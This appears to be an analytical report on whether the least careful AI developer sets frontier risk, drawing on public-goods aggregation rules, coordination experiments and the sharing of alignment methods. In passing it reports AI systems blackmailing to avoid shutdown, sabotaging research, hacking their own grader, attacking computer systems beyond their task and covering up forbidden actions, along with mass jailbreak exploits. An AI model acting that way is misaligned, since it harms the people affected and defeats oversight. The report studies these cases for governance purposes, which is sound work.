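# Is frontier AI risk set by the least careful developer?

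## The claim and the terms it uses

Companies around the world train AI models capable enough to help someone do serious harm, and some work harder than others to prevent it. A common worry in AI governance is that the least careful of these companies determines how much risk everyone faces, whatever the rest do. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, recently expressed this worry in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic wrote that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The same words appear in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, and both versions add that the situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic was therefore forecasting what would happen in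 a hypothetical case, not describing today's industry.

Money and political attention for AI safety are limited, and where they should go depends partly on whether the claim is true. If the least careful developer decides the risk, a regulator or funder gains most by making that developer more careful, and further improvement at an already careful company does almost nothing to reduce the risk. If not, it may be better to support the leaders, whose discoveries others can copy, or to get every developer to improve a little. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that concentrating on individual firms wastes time when a protection needs international coordination, and that negotiating an international agreement wastes time when single firms could provide the protection themselves.

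### Level, pace and standard

Setting the pace can mean several things, and people often treat an argument for one as support for the others. The least careful developer might set the level of risk, so that everyone is exactly as safe as its precautions allow. It might set the pace of development, so that others cannot slow down while it continues. Or it might set the standard, so that others drop their own precautions to match.

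Taken strictly, the claim about level means that if one of ten developers were careless, better protections at the other nine would not reduce the risk at all. The usual support for it is that harm from AI can spread far from where it starts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, points out that misuse and malfunctions in one place can cause harm anywhere in the world. This means a careless developer can hurt people who never chose its products, but not that the other nine make no difference, because harm from their models can spread too. Anthropic writes that the overall level of catastrophic risk depends on the actions of multiple developers, which is milder than the sentence about pace and compatible with each developer adding a share.

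*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) comes closer to the strict version, warning that one AI developer's carelessness could devastate the entire industry. Much of the damage it describes is commercial. In its scenario, the public turns against AI after a disaster, as it turned against nuclear power after the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island, and careful firms lose their market along with the careless one. Because rivals would bear most of that loss, each firm has a reason to cut corners. This is a good argument that developers will take too little care, but it concerns who bears the losses after a disaster and leaves open whether the least careful firm alone determines how likely one is.

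A careless developer can still be slow, so the least careful one sets the pace only if skipping precautions saves it enough time to take the lead, or to get so close behind that the leader won't risk waiting. Suppose the leader would reach some capability L months before its nearest rival, but decides to delay by D months. If the rival keeps to its schedule, the world reaches that capability later by L or D months, whichever is smaller. Any delay beyond L months only puts the rival further ahead.

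In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. He wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If Anthropic were two months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would hold back the frontier by six weeks, and a six-month delay would hold it back by two months. If a rival were already ahead, neither delay would affect the frontier.

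Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, follows the same reasoning to its conclusion. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so international coordination is probably necessary. In this argument, the limit on slowing down depends on how close the rival is and whether it will wait. How careful the rival is matters only indirectly, because a scrupulous rival that refused to slow down would impose the same limit.

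There are arguments on both sides about whether the least careful developer sets the standard that others adopt. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) is a close reading of OpenAI's policy for handling severe risks. It concludes that the way the policy accounts for competition makes OpenAI more tolerant of releasing dangerous capabilities. It counts this as support for the hypothesis of a race to the bottom, in which developers lower their protections because their rivals have. The evidence is the wording of one company's policy, which doesn't show what OpenAI went on to release.

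Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "race to the top" instead. Other companies can adopt a safety technique once somebody has published it. Amodei also asks recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". He is not a neutral source, and he doesn't say how many cases he has seen. He grants that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real", and that a leading company does more to raise other companies' standards than one further behind. Both races may well be happening at once, over different practices. The claim about level can also be true even if the claim about the standard is false, since a developer that nobody imitates can still be dangerous.

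### Developers, protections and public goods

In this report, a developer is an organisation that trains AI models, and a frontier developer trains models at or near the highest capability available. Care is the effort a developer puts into preventing harm to others. It is easily confused with capability, which is what the models can do, and with exposure, which is how much risky activity takes place, for instance how many people use a model or how many tasks it carries out on its own. A reckless company adds little to the risk of chemical weapons if its model can't provide useful chemistry knowledge. Rare failures have many chances to happen at a company with hundreds of millions of users, even if it is conscientious. So when a careless developer turns out to be dangerous, some of the danger may come from its models' capability or its exposure.

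Alignment research, one of several ways developers and researchers protect against harm, aims to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Definitions vary, and not all are compatible. Bengio and colleagues use "alignment" to mean creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and note that most current work focuses on behaviour. Alignment research produces mostly knowledge, so one laboratory's result might help another.

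A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could seriously help someone cause severe harm, or cause it itself. Testers try to draw out a particular ability, such as breaking into computer networks or planning work with viruses, and compare the result with what people can do. The Singapore Consensus cites a study in which frontier models surpassed PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology laboratory protocols. A positive result is much more informative than a negative one, because a model may be capable of worse behaviour than testers find. An evaluation makes a model safer only if somebody acts on the result.

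Deployment safeguards limit harmful use of a model after its release. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic lists classifiers (separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs), exemptions for trusted users, deliberate attempts by testers to break the protections, and rewards for outsiders who find a way past them. People still get past safeguards, and the Singapore Consensus describes a 2025 competition that collected more than 60,000 successful exploits against 19 AI models already in public use.

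How well such safeguards can work depends on who holds the model. A closed model stays on computers that the developer controls, and the public uses it through an app or a programming interface, so the developer can watch for abuse, close accounts and withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, the numbers that training produces, and then run and change the model. Filters on the developer's servers no longer apply, users can retrain the model until it stops refusing requests, and nobody can recall the copies. In mid-2026 Bengio and colleagues put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. Publishing weights is not in itself a sign of carelessness, since a developer can first remove dangerous material from the training data, which the same agenda describes as currently the hardest safeguard to strip out after release.

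The last term, "public good", comes from economics. It means something that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop anyone from using. Blomquist and colleagues give a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as examples. Ocean fish fail the first condition, since a fish that one fleet catches is gone for the rest. Satellite networks fail the second, because an operator can shut out people who don't pay. Knowledge from AI safety research often meets both conditions, although the computing power and specialists that produce it meet neither.

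Markets tend to supply too little of a public good because whoever provides it captures only part of the benefit, and others can wait for someone else to provide it. The amount supplied also depends on how contributions combine. The smallest contribution determines what everyone gets from a weakest-link good, while the largest determines it for a best-shot good.

### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

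The answer may also differ from one kind of harm to another. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a scientific assessment with expert advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. It sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and divides malfunctions into reliability problems and loss of control. Systemic risks, such as effects on the labour market, depend more on how widely people use AI than on any one developer's precautions, so they have little bearing on the claim. That leaves malicious use, reliability problems and loss of control to consider separately.

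Misuse is harm that a person intends and an AI model helps cause. In 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that attackers had used its model for a largely automated set of cyberattacks. The worry about the least careful developer applies most naturally to misuse, because someone planning it can choose whichever sufficiently capable model is least likely to refuse.

Accidents in ordinary use happen without anyone intending harm. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests reportedly failed to catch that a version of its GPT-4o model was so flattering and agreeable that it affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. Harm of this sort falls first on the developer's own users, so a very careless company with few users can still cause fewer accidents than a careful company with many.

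Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. That has not happened, but milder incidents point towards it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes one in which a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the program that was grading their work. One target was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. If he is right, one failure at one developer might be enough to cause loss of control, and good behaviour by every other company's systems would not undo it.

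All three examples come from leading companies, and Amodei adds that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. This is weak evidence about which developer is least careful, because the leaders have the most capable models, very large numbers of users and a habit of publishing what goes wrong. But the incidents do count against the view that the danger will come only from companies behind the leaders.

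### Why biological laboratories are a fair test

Frontier AI is too new for anyone to have seen the effects of decades of uneven care. High-containment biological laboratories have a longer record. They are built for work with dangerous pathogens and operate at biosafety level 3 or 4, the upper two of four levels. Many independent institutions run them, under different governments and with widely varying care. An escaped pathogen can spread far beyond the country it escaped in because, as Blomquist and colleagues note, contagions cross borders regardless of national measures. Governments and international bodies have also spent decades trying to fix weak spots through written standards, inspections and help for poorer laboratories, so there are remedies to study as well as failures. Laboratories compete for grants and discoveries, but they are not racing to build an ever more capable product,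 so their record is mainly evidence about the level of risk and the spread of standards, and much less about pace. The comparison is also limited because nobody can copy a pathogen over the internet as they can an open-weight model.

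## Rules for how separate efforts add up

Whether one careless AI developer can undo everyone else's care depends on how their efforts combine. Economists use the term "aggregation rule" for how separate contributions to a public good determine the amount everyone gets. They usually assumed that contributions simply add up. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared that case with weakest-link and best-shot goods and showed that people have very different incentives to contribute to each.

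### Sum, minimum and maximum

Suppose there are n actors. Actor 1 contributes x₁, actor 2 contributes x₂, and so on, and everyone ends up with an amount X of the good. Then:

- for a summation good, X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- for a weakest-link good, X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), the smallest contribution
- for a best-shot good, X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), the largest contribution

*Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) retells Hirshleifer's example of a weakest-link good, a circular island's dike, whose lowest stretch determines how safe every islander is. Its example of a best-shot good is research, where the greatest effort achieves a breakthrough that everyone can use. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates all three rules with a city's defences. Defence is a summation good if there is one wall and its strength depends on the builders' total labour. It is a weakest-link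 good if the wall varies in height and the city is only as safe as the wall's lowest point. It is a best-shot good if the city has several walls and only the highest matters.

Say three builders contribute 2, 5 and 9 units. The sum is 16, the minimum 2 and the maximum 9. One more unit from the builder who contributes least raises the sum to 17 and the minimum to 3, but not the maximum. One more from the builder who contributes most raises the sum and the maximum, but not the minimum. One more from the middle builder raises only the sum. The strict version of the claim about AI is that safety is a weakest-link good, where only the minimum counts, so nine careful developers make no difference if the tenth is careless.

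Arce and Sandler think these strict forms are uncommon among the problems that countries face together, and they define two milder ones. With a weaker-link good, increasing the smallest contribution helps most, increasing the next smallest helps somewhat less, and so on. Their examples are pest eradication, protection against computer viruses on a shared network, and the enforcement of treaties against smuggling. With a better-shot good, the order is reversed, so the largest contribution matters most but the others still help. For example, the world had two polio vaccines, Salk's and Sabin's, and the second-best one was still useful.

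Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to the original article, gives a formula for cases between summation and weakest link. Rank the contributions from smallest to largest, multiply each by a weight, and add the results:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary sum. If the first weight is 1 and the rest are 0, it is the minimum. With weights of 1, ½ and ¼, the three builders would produce 2 + 2.5 + 2.25 = 6.75 units of defence, and an extra unit of work from the laziest would be worth four times as much as one from the most industrious. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, use a formula that covers the whole range. Leaving out the weights they attach to each person, it is

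X = (x₁^ρ + x₂^ρ + … + xₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is 1, X is the sum of the contributions. X approaches the smallest contribution as ρ falls towards minus infinity, and the largest as ρ rises towards plus infinity. A protection can therefore be more or less of a weakest-link good, and even where the least careful actor matters most, the others may matter too.

### Why actors match the lowest, or leave it to one

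Suppose each unit of a weakest-link good is worth b to every actor, and each unit of effort costs the person making it c, with b greater than c. Actor i then receives

b · min(x₁, …, xₙ) − c · xᵢ

Suppose the lowest contribution among the others is 4. If actor i is giving 3, one more unit raises the minimum to 4 and leaves i better off by b − c. If i is already giving 4, another unit doesn't raise the minimum and leaves i worse off by c. So i does best by giving exactly 4. The same reasoning works for any number, so every common level of effort is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that nobody can improve on by changing only their own. Everyone giving 7 and everyone giving 1 are both equilibria, but each actor is better off by 6(b − c) when everyone gives 7.

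In practice, extra protection is worth less the more of it there is, so each actor has a preferred level, the one it would choose if its own contribution set the protection for everyone. Cornes and Hartley prove that, with ordinary preferences, the equilibria are all the common levels from zero up to the lowest preferred level. If one islander wants a dike of 3 metres and the rest want 10, they get at most 3. Varian reaches a similar result for computer systems, where effort raises the probability that the system works. Under weakest link, reliability depends on the actor with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost. That actor isn't necessarily negligent, since it may have less to lose from a failure or face higher costs for the same precaution.

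Hirshleifer expected people to settle at the highest equilibrium, since they all prefer it. Cornes and Hartley give a theoretical reason to doubt this. Each weaker-link good described by their formula has only one equilibrium. As the good approaches a strict weakest link, that equilibrium does not usually end up at the level everyone would like best.

Matching can also break down if the rule is even slightly milder than the strict minimum. In one of Arce and Sandler's examples, two countries can each contribute 0, 1 or 2 units to a weaker-link good, at a cost of 2 per unit. If both contribute 2 units, each gets a benefit of 8 and keeps 4 after costs. But each would then cut back to 1 unit, because doing so saves 2 in cost and loses only 1.5 in benefit. If neither country chooses at random, the only equilibria have one country contributing 1 unit and the other nothing, with net gains of 1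 and 3. Both would do better if each contributed 2 units. In another of their examples, where benefits fall off less steeply, both countries contributing 2 units is an equilibrium. Whether a laggard's partners will keep up their effort therefore depends on how much good that effort does while the laggard is behind, as well as on who matters most.

Best-shot goods encourage free-riding much more directly. Suppose a discovery is worth 2 to each of several laboratories, costs 1 to make, and only has to be made once. Each laboratory does best to wait if another will make the discovery, and to make it itself if no other will. In equilibrium, one laboratory makes the discovery and the rest get it for free, but the payoffs don't determine which one makes it.

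If the laboratories can't agree on which of them should do the work, they may all wait. Suppose there are two, and each works on the problem with the same probability. Working brings a guaranteed gain of 1, while waiting brings 2 if the other laboratory works and nothing if it doesn't. The two options are equally good when the other laboratory works half the time, so in equilibrium each works half the time, and there is a 25% chance that neither makes the discovery. With ten laboratories, the same calculation gives a 46% chance that nobody makes it, because each has nine others to rely on. A laboratory that does supply a best-shot good will still tend to stop too early, because it captures only part of the benefit.

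Varian finds the same extreme free-riding under summation, in a model where each unit of effort costs the same as the last. The agent with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work. This may be the wrong agent, because one who could do the work at lower cost may care less about the result.

Adding agents makes a system more reliable under summation, because the lowest cost of effort among them is likely to fall, and less reliable under weakest link, because the highest is likely to rise. In this model, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable because the agents differ. Varian shows that if all the agents are identical, adding more does not change its reliability.

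The rules also call for different legal remedies. Under summation in Varian's model, a court need only charge the agent who could have prevented a failure most cheaply for the losses the failure causes others. Under weakest link, such strict liability isn't generally adequate, and a court has to set a standard of due care and make anyone who falls short of it pay. The standard also gives everyone the same level to aim for, out of the many possible common levels.

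### Paying for somebody else's contribution

An islander whose stretch of dike is already high gains nothing by building it higher. Raising a neighbour's low stretch may be a much better use of the money, even if the islander doesn't care about the neighbour.

Suppose each unit of protection is worth b = 3 to each of five islanders and costs c = 1 to build. Four of them can afford 10 units, but the fifth can afford only 2, so all five stop at 2. One of the rich islanders then offers to pay for the poor one's next unit. The donor spends 1 on the neighbour's stretch and 1 on matching it, and gets 3 in extra protection, for a net gain of 1. The other three rich islanders each add a unit for a net gain of 2, and the poor islander gains 3 at no cost. The same deal is worth making for every further unit up to 10. A lone donor gains whenever b is more than 2c. If the four rich islanders split the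 cost of the poor one's unit equally, they each gain whenever b is more than 1.25c.

Cornes and Hartley point to a small literature, mostly by Sandler and Vicary, on weakest-link games in which players can transfer income like this. The reasoning would apply to rich countries that pay for safer laboratories in poorer ones. But each rich islander would rather another paid, because the donor gains 1 and the onlookers gain 2, which encourages free-riding on the donations themselves. An offer to help poor neighbours also gives others a reason to claim to be poor.

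Money can also fix only some shortfalls. The poor islander in the example wants a higher dike and will build one if someone else pays. An actor whose cost exceeds its benefit needs a payment of at least the difference before it will act, and someone has to check that it did the work. If it skimps in order to overtake a rival, the payment also has to cover whatever it expects to win.

According to Cornes and Hartley, payments can help with best-shot goods too, by determining who does the work and leaving everyone better off.

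### Experiments on weakest links

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1987), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the three rules on people. Their theory predicted the least free-riding under weakest link and the most under best shot. The results strongly confirmed this when participants moved in turn. When participants chose simultaneously, by sealed bid, they moved only part of the way towards the outcome that theory recommends. Varian's analysis suggests that taking turns would help with a weakest-link good because the first player can safely choose the highest level that both want, knowing that the second will see it and match it.

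Larger groups choosing at the same time did much worse. The best-known evidence comes from *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes the design in detail. Groups of 14 to 16 undergraduates played for money and were not allowed to talk. In each round, everyone picked an effort from 1 to 7. A player received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. Each player got $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 got 10 cents.

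After the third round, the lowest effort in all seven groups was 1, and by the tenth round 72% of players were choosing 1. They understood the game, since 84% chose 7 immediately when the experimenters made effort free, and 96% had reached it by the fifth round. When the experimenters brought the cost back, 84% were choosing 1 within five rounds. In pairs, by contrast, 90% of players reached 7 within seven rounds when the same two people stayed together, but there was no clear trend when partners changed every round.

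In a large group, a player can sensibly choose 1 even if each of the others will probably choose 7. Suppose the player thinks each of the others will choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 then pays better on average than choosing 1 only if there is more than an even chance that all of the others choose 7. With one partner, that partner only has to be more likely than not to choose 7. With 15 others deciding independently, each of them has to be more than 95% likely to choose it.

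Weber, in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, combines results from several experiments of this kind. By the fifth round, the lowest effort had fallen to 1 in 5% of pairs, 37% of groups of three, 80% of groups of six, and every group of eight or more. Weber then tested whether large groups could coordinate better if they grew slowly. In all five groups that started with 12 members, the lowest effort fell to 1. Other groups started as pairs and gradually grew to 12. Several of these kept the lowest effort above 1, in some cases at the highest possible level, when newcomers had seen the group's record. Every group whose newcomers hadn't seen it fell to 1. It may therefore be easier to build a common standard by starting with a small group and adding members who can see its record than by starting with everyone at once.

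Large groups do not always collapse. *When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006) reviewed the later experiments and concluded that failures of this kind are probably the exception, both in experiments and outside them. Groups did better when the good outcome paid more or when players could adjust their effort in smaller steps. Longer play also helps. In an earlier experiment described in *Do we all coordinate in the long run*, only one of six groups reached the best outcome in ten rounds, compared with five of six when play went on for longer. AI developers can talk to each other and can interact more than ten times. But unlike the students in the experiments, they also compete for customers, so the experiments are better evidence about mistrust than about rivalry.

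A more recent experiment deals with a familiar problem in safety work, which is that nobody knows how much effort is enough. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, put 580 students in groups of ten and gave each student 20 tokens. Contributing a token cost its owner 10 cents for the first ten and 50 cents after that, and each contributed token paid 5 cents to every member of the group. If the group missed the threshold, each member lost €15. In the weakest-link version every member had to reach the threshold, while in the summation version only the group's total had to reach a threshold ten times as high. Some groups knew the exact threshold (15 tokens each, or 150 in total). Others knew only that it lay in a narrow range (14 to 16 each) or a wide one (10 to 20 each), with the summation ranges again ten times as high.

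Weakest-link groups were highly successful when the threshold was known but almost always failed when it was uncertain. Uncertainty made no significant difference to summation groups, where generous members could make up for those who gave little. The payoffs suggest that uncertainty made it harder for weakest-link groups to settle on a number. When everybody knows that the threshold is 15, the equilibria are for everyone to give 15 or for everyone to give nothing, and 15 is the obvious choice. When the threshold could be anywhere from 10 to 20, every common contribution from 10 to 20 is also an equilibrium, and no number stands out. An extra token is still worth giving if everyone else matches it, since it costs a net 45 cents and cuts the expected loss by about €1.36, but it has no benefit if even one member doesn't match it.

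Each student played twice, in different groups. Before the second round, members could make non-binding pledges and suggest how much the group should give in total. These pledges and suggestions improved the chances of success under both rules, particularly under weakest link. People promised more than they would otherwise have given, and were more likely to keep a promise when others had promised something similar. Carlsson and colleagues' results are encouraging for voluntary commitments, as long as they contain a definite number. However, nobody in the experiment could gain by getting ahead of the others, so it can't show whether such promises would hold in a race.

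### When any one failure is enough

Safety isn't a weakest-link good just because one failure could hurt everyone. Flood protection on an island is a weakest-link good because the sea comes over the lowest stretch of the dike, so the higher stretches don't affect whether the island floods. Laboratories and AI developers, by contrast, each have their own chance of an accident, and a careful one can have an accident in a year when a careless one doesn't.

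Suppose that actor i has a probability pᵢ of causing a disaster over some period, and that the actors' failures are independent of each other. The chance that actor i avoids disaster is 1 − pᵢ. Multiplying these together gives the chance that everybody avoids it, so the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If four actors each have a 1% chance of failure and a fifth has a 10% chance, then under the independent-failure rule the chance that none fails is 0.99⁴ × 0.9, or about 0.865. That leaves about a 13.5% chance of at least one disaster. The table compares two ways of reducing the risk, for this group and for a larger one.

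| | Four actors at 1%, one at 10% | Forty actors at 1%, one at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one disaster | 13.5% | 39.8% |
| After bringing the worst actor down to 1% | 4.9% | 33.8% |
| After halving the risk at all the others | 11.8% | 26.4% |

Improving the worst actor does far more good in the small group, but halving everyone else's risk does more in the large group, even though the worst actor is as bad as before. With these probabilities, the switch happens at 19 other actors. The worst actor accounts for most of the total risk only when the others are few or very safe.

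A regulator facing the large group should still start with the worst actor if each actor takes about the same effort to reform. Improving the worst actor removes 6 percentage points of risk, while halving the risk at the other forty removes 13.4 points, or about a third of a point per actor. The regulator should then move on to the other forty, because most of the risk comes from them. This order would change if the worst actor were much harder to influence than the rest, or if one easy measure could improve all forty together.

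The failures may not be independent. For example, several developers might copy the same flawed safeguard. However the failures are connected, the chance of at least one is between the largest individual probability and the sum of them all, which is 10% to 14% for the small group and 10% to 50% for the large one. If the safer actors fail only when the least careful one does, the risk is at the bottom of the range and the least careful actor alone sets it.

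Each probability in the formula also combines the developer's care with its model's capability and how much people use it. If a developer's model causes a disaster once in a million uses, on average, the chance of at least one disaster after a million uses is 63%. A developer a hundred times more careless, with one disaster in ten thousand uses, has only about a 1% chance if people use its model a hundred times. The actor with the largest pᵢ may therefore be quite careful.

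### Sorting AI safety among the rules

Blomquist and colleagues have made a first attempt to match parts of AI safety to these rules. They class the joint development of standards for assessing safety as aggregate effort, their name for summation, and compare it to regulating the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which required participation from both the countries that made them and those that used them. They class basic safety capabilities and monitoring in every jurisdiction where anyone develops or deploys AI as weakest link, like surveillance for new diseases. They class fundamental advances in formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets a specification) and robustness (keeping a system reliable in difficult conditions) as best shot. Once somebody has made such an advance, everyone could use it.

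The best-shot examples fit well, provided that whoever makes the discovery shares it. The other examples are more doubtful. Blomquist and colleagues call monitoring a weakest-link good because unsafe development in any location could create risks for all. But that would be equally true under the independent-failure rule, where good monitoring in nine countries reduces the risk even if the tenth has none. A small group of experts can write a good standard for the whole world, so writing standards is closer to best shot. The difficulty is getting developers to follow them. Blomquist and colleagues worry about "regulatory flight", in which developers move to places with less burdensome rules. If they do, the laxest jurisdiction matters more than a simple sum would suggest.

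Three questions help to avoid this kind of confusion when classifying a protection.

If others can copy one actor's work at little extra cost, so that it protects everyone, the protection is close to a best-shot good, and it makes sense to back whoever is most likely to succeed. If every actor has to repeat the work, the best actor's effort protects only that actor.

Can one failure harm everyone? A careless actor affects other people's safety only if the damage spreads beyond that actor and its customers. If it does, the next question helps to determine whether that actor alone decides the outcome.

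The rules differ in whether others can make up for one party's shortfall. On the island, a higher wall on the north side does nothing for the south, so others can help only by paying for the low stretch. In the summation version of Carlsson and colleagues' experiment, anyone with spare tokens could make up the difference. Where others can compensate only in part, the good is a weaker-link one. Where they can't compensate but can reduce their own separate chances of failure, the independent-failure rule is the better model.

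Discovering a protection and using it can follow different rules. Inventing the polio vaccine was a best-shot good, because the whole world could use the result. Eradicating polio is much closer to a weakest-link good, since the virus can return from any country where too few children are vaccinated.

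## Alignment research: does one discovery protect everyone?

A training method is information, which is the main reason to think that alignment research is a best-shot good. If one laboratory finds a way to stop AI systems from deceiving people, every developer could in principle use it. The least careful developer would then matter much less, since it would benefit from the most careful one's research without doing any of its own. For this to happen, four things have to be true:

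- Other developers can copy the method for much less than it cost to discover.
- The discoverer shares it.
- It works on other developers' models.
- Other developers will bear the cost of using it.

There is good evidence that copying is cheap. The evidence that developers will pay to use what they copy is much weaker.

### The cost of copying

In 2025 Anthropic researchers reported that models from across the industry sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional ethical dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for training that would prevent this. They tested whether Claude Sonnet 4 would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime when given the opportunity, and it misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

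They first generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI had behaved well. This reduced the rate only to 15%. They then produced new transcripts in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics and values, and the rate fell to about 3%. With a larger set of these, about 85 million tokens (words or pieces of words), it fell to about 1%.

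A very different dataset did as well with only 3 million tokens. It contains conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. The most important step was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of the values and behaviour it wants from Claude. A model trained on data made without that step misbehaved 19% of the time.

Finding this out took many experiments, but a rival could reproduce the dataset with far fewer. Its three million tokens are roughly two million words, which a capable model can write. Kutasov and colleagues published the steps and the instructions they used to get better reasoning in the earlier transcripts. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is free for anyone to use for any purpose. Li, Wichers and colleagues released the code for a related method with *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026).

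Discovery may be getting easier too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to search the literature, propose a remedy and test it by training a model for about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor. The agents worked on ten problems, including deception and excessive flattery. Their best methods did better than those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. A developer with good agents might therefore not have to wait for a more careful rival to publish. However, Chen and colleagues deliberately chose problems that public benchmarks already measure, and agents can't work this way on a problem that nobody knows how to score.

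### What developers share and what they keep

Kutasov and colleagues say they hope other frontier laboratories will apply similar techniques. Anthropic used the techniques in every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, released in November 2025, but the article didn't appear until May 2026. That six-month delay is long in an industry whose leaders are often only a few months apart.

A company has less reason to share an alignment method that would also improve its rivals' products, and many would. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) points out that the same technique often makes a system both more useful and less likely to cause an accident, because the system acts as its developer intended. The paper argues that public funders should favour work that reduces risk a lot relative to how much it increases usefulness, since companies already have strong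 reasons to pay for usefulness.

The overlap also gives well-meaning researchers a reason for secrecy. Blomquist and colleagues describe a tension between sharing safety advances and limiting the spread of capabilities with risky security or military uses. Guest and colleagues suggest sharing some such findings only with groups working to reduce AI risks, perhaps through national AI safety institutes. This seems sensible if a finding would mostly speed up development of more capable models. But a list of trusted recipients would probably leave out the careless developers, who most need the safety benefit.

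Cooperation among the leading developers has the same limitation. In September 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026). That is encouraging for those three companies, but it doesn't mean anyone else will receive the results.

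Developers also keep most of their training process secret, including details that could affect whether a published method works. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes how this secrecy hampered a study of the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra works at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR sent questions to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but every question had to have an obvious connection to the risk, so it couldn't just ask the companies to describe their training in detail. The companies could also redact what they had told METR, and for months only a small group there could discuss all the answers. Cotra would like complete openness about research, but recognises that it would wipe out the companies' "ludicrously valuable IP".

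### Whether it works on someone else's model

An alignment method might not work in situations unlike the ones in training, or on another developer's models. Most of the evidence is about new situations.

Kutasov and colleagues found large differences between training methods. Training on dilemmas that resembled the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in a broader set of automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, had a blackmail rate close to zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Training on the advice conversations improved results in the broader audits as well. In another experiment, a model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% after training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving well, although the stories were not specifically about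 blackmail. Improvements from the constitution documents also persisted after later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

Seven months later, another Anthropic researcher was more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious training generalised badly and were reporting on methods that did better. But by December 2026 Anthropic had been using those better methods for about a year, yet Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. A rival that copies Anthropic's methods therefore shouldn't expect them to protect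 it fully.

There is much less evidence about other developers' models. Kutasov and colleagues worked only with Claude, mostly with its small and medium-sized versions. They warn that other companies' models may respond differently, and that details they didn't document may matter. Chen and colleagues found that their agents' best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one they had trained, which suggests size alone need not be an obstacle.

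Li and colleagues add a stage before the usual alignment training, in which a model learns from documents about how its developer wants it to behave. They found that two models given identical alignment training afterward could end up with different values, depending on what those documents described. A developer that copied the later training without the earlier stage might therefore get a different result. The best evidence would come from rivals trying one another's methods on their own models and publishing the results, and Kutasov and colleagues call for this kind of replication.

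### Who pays to use it

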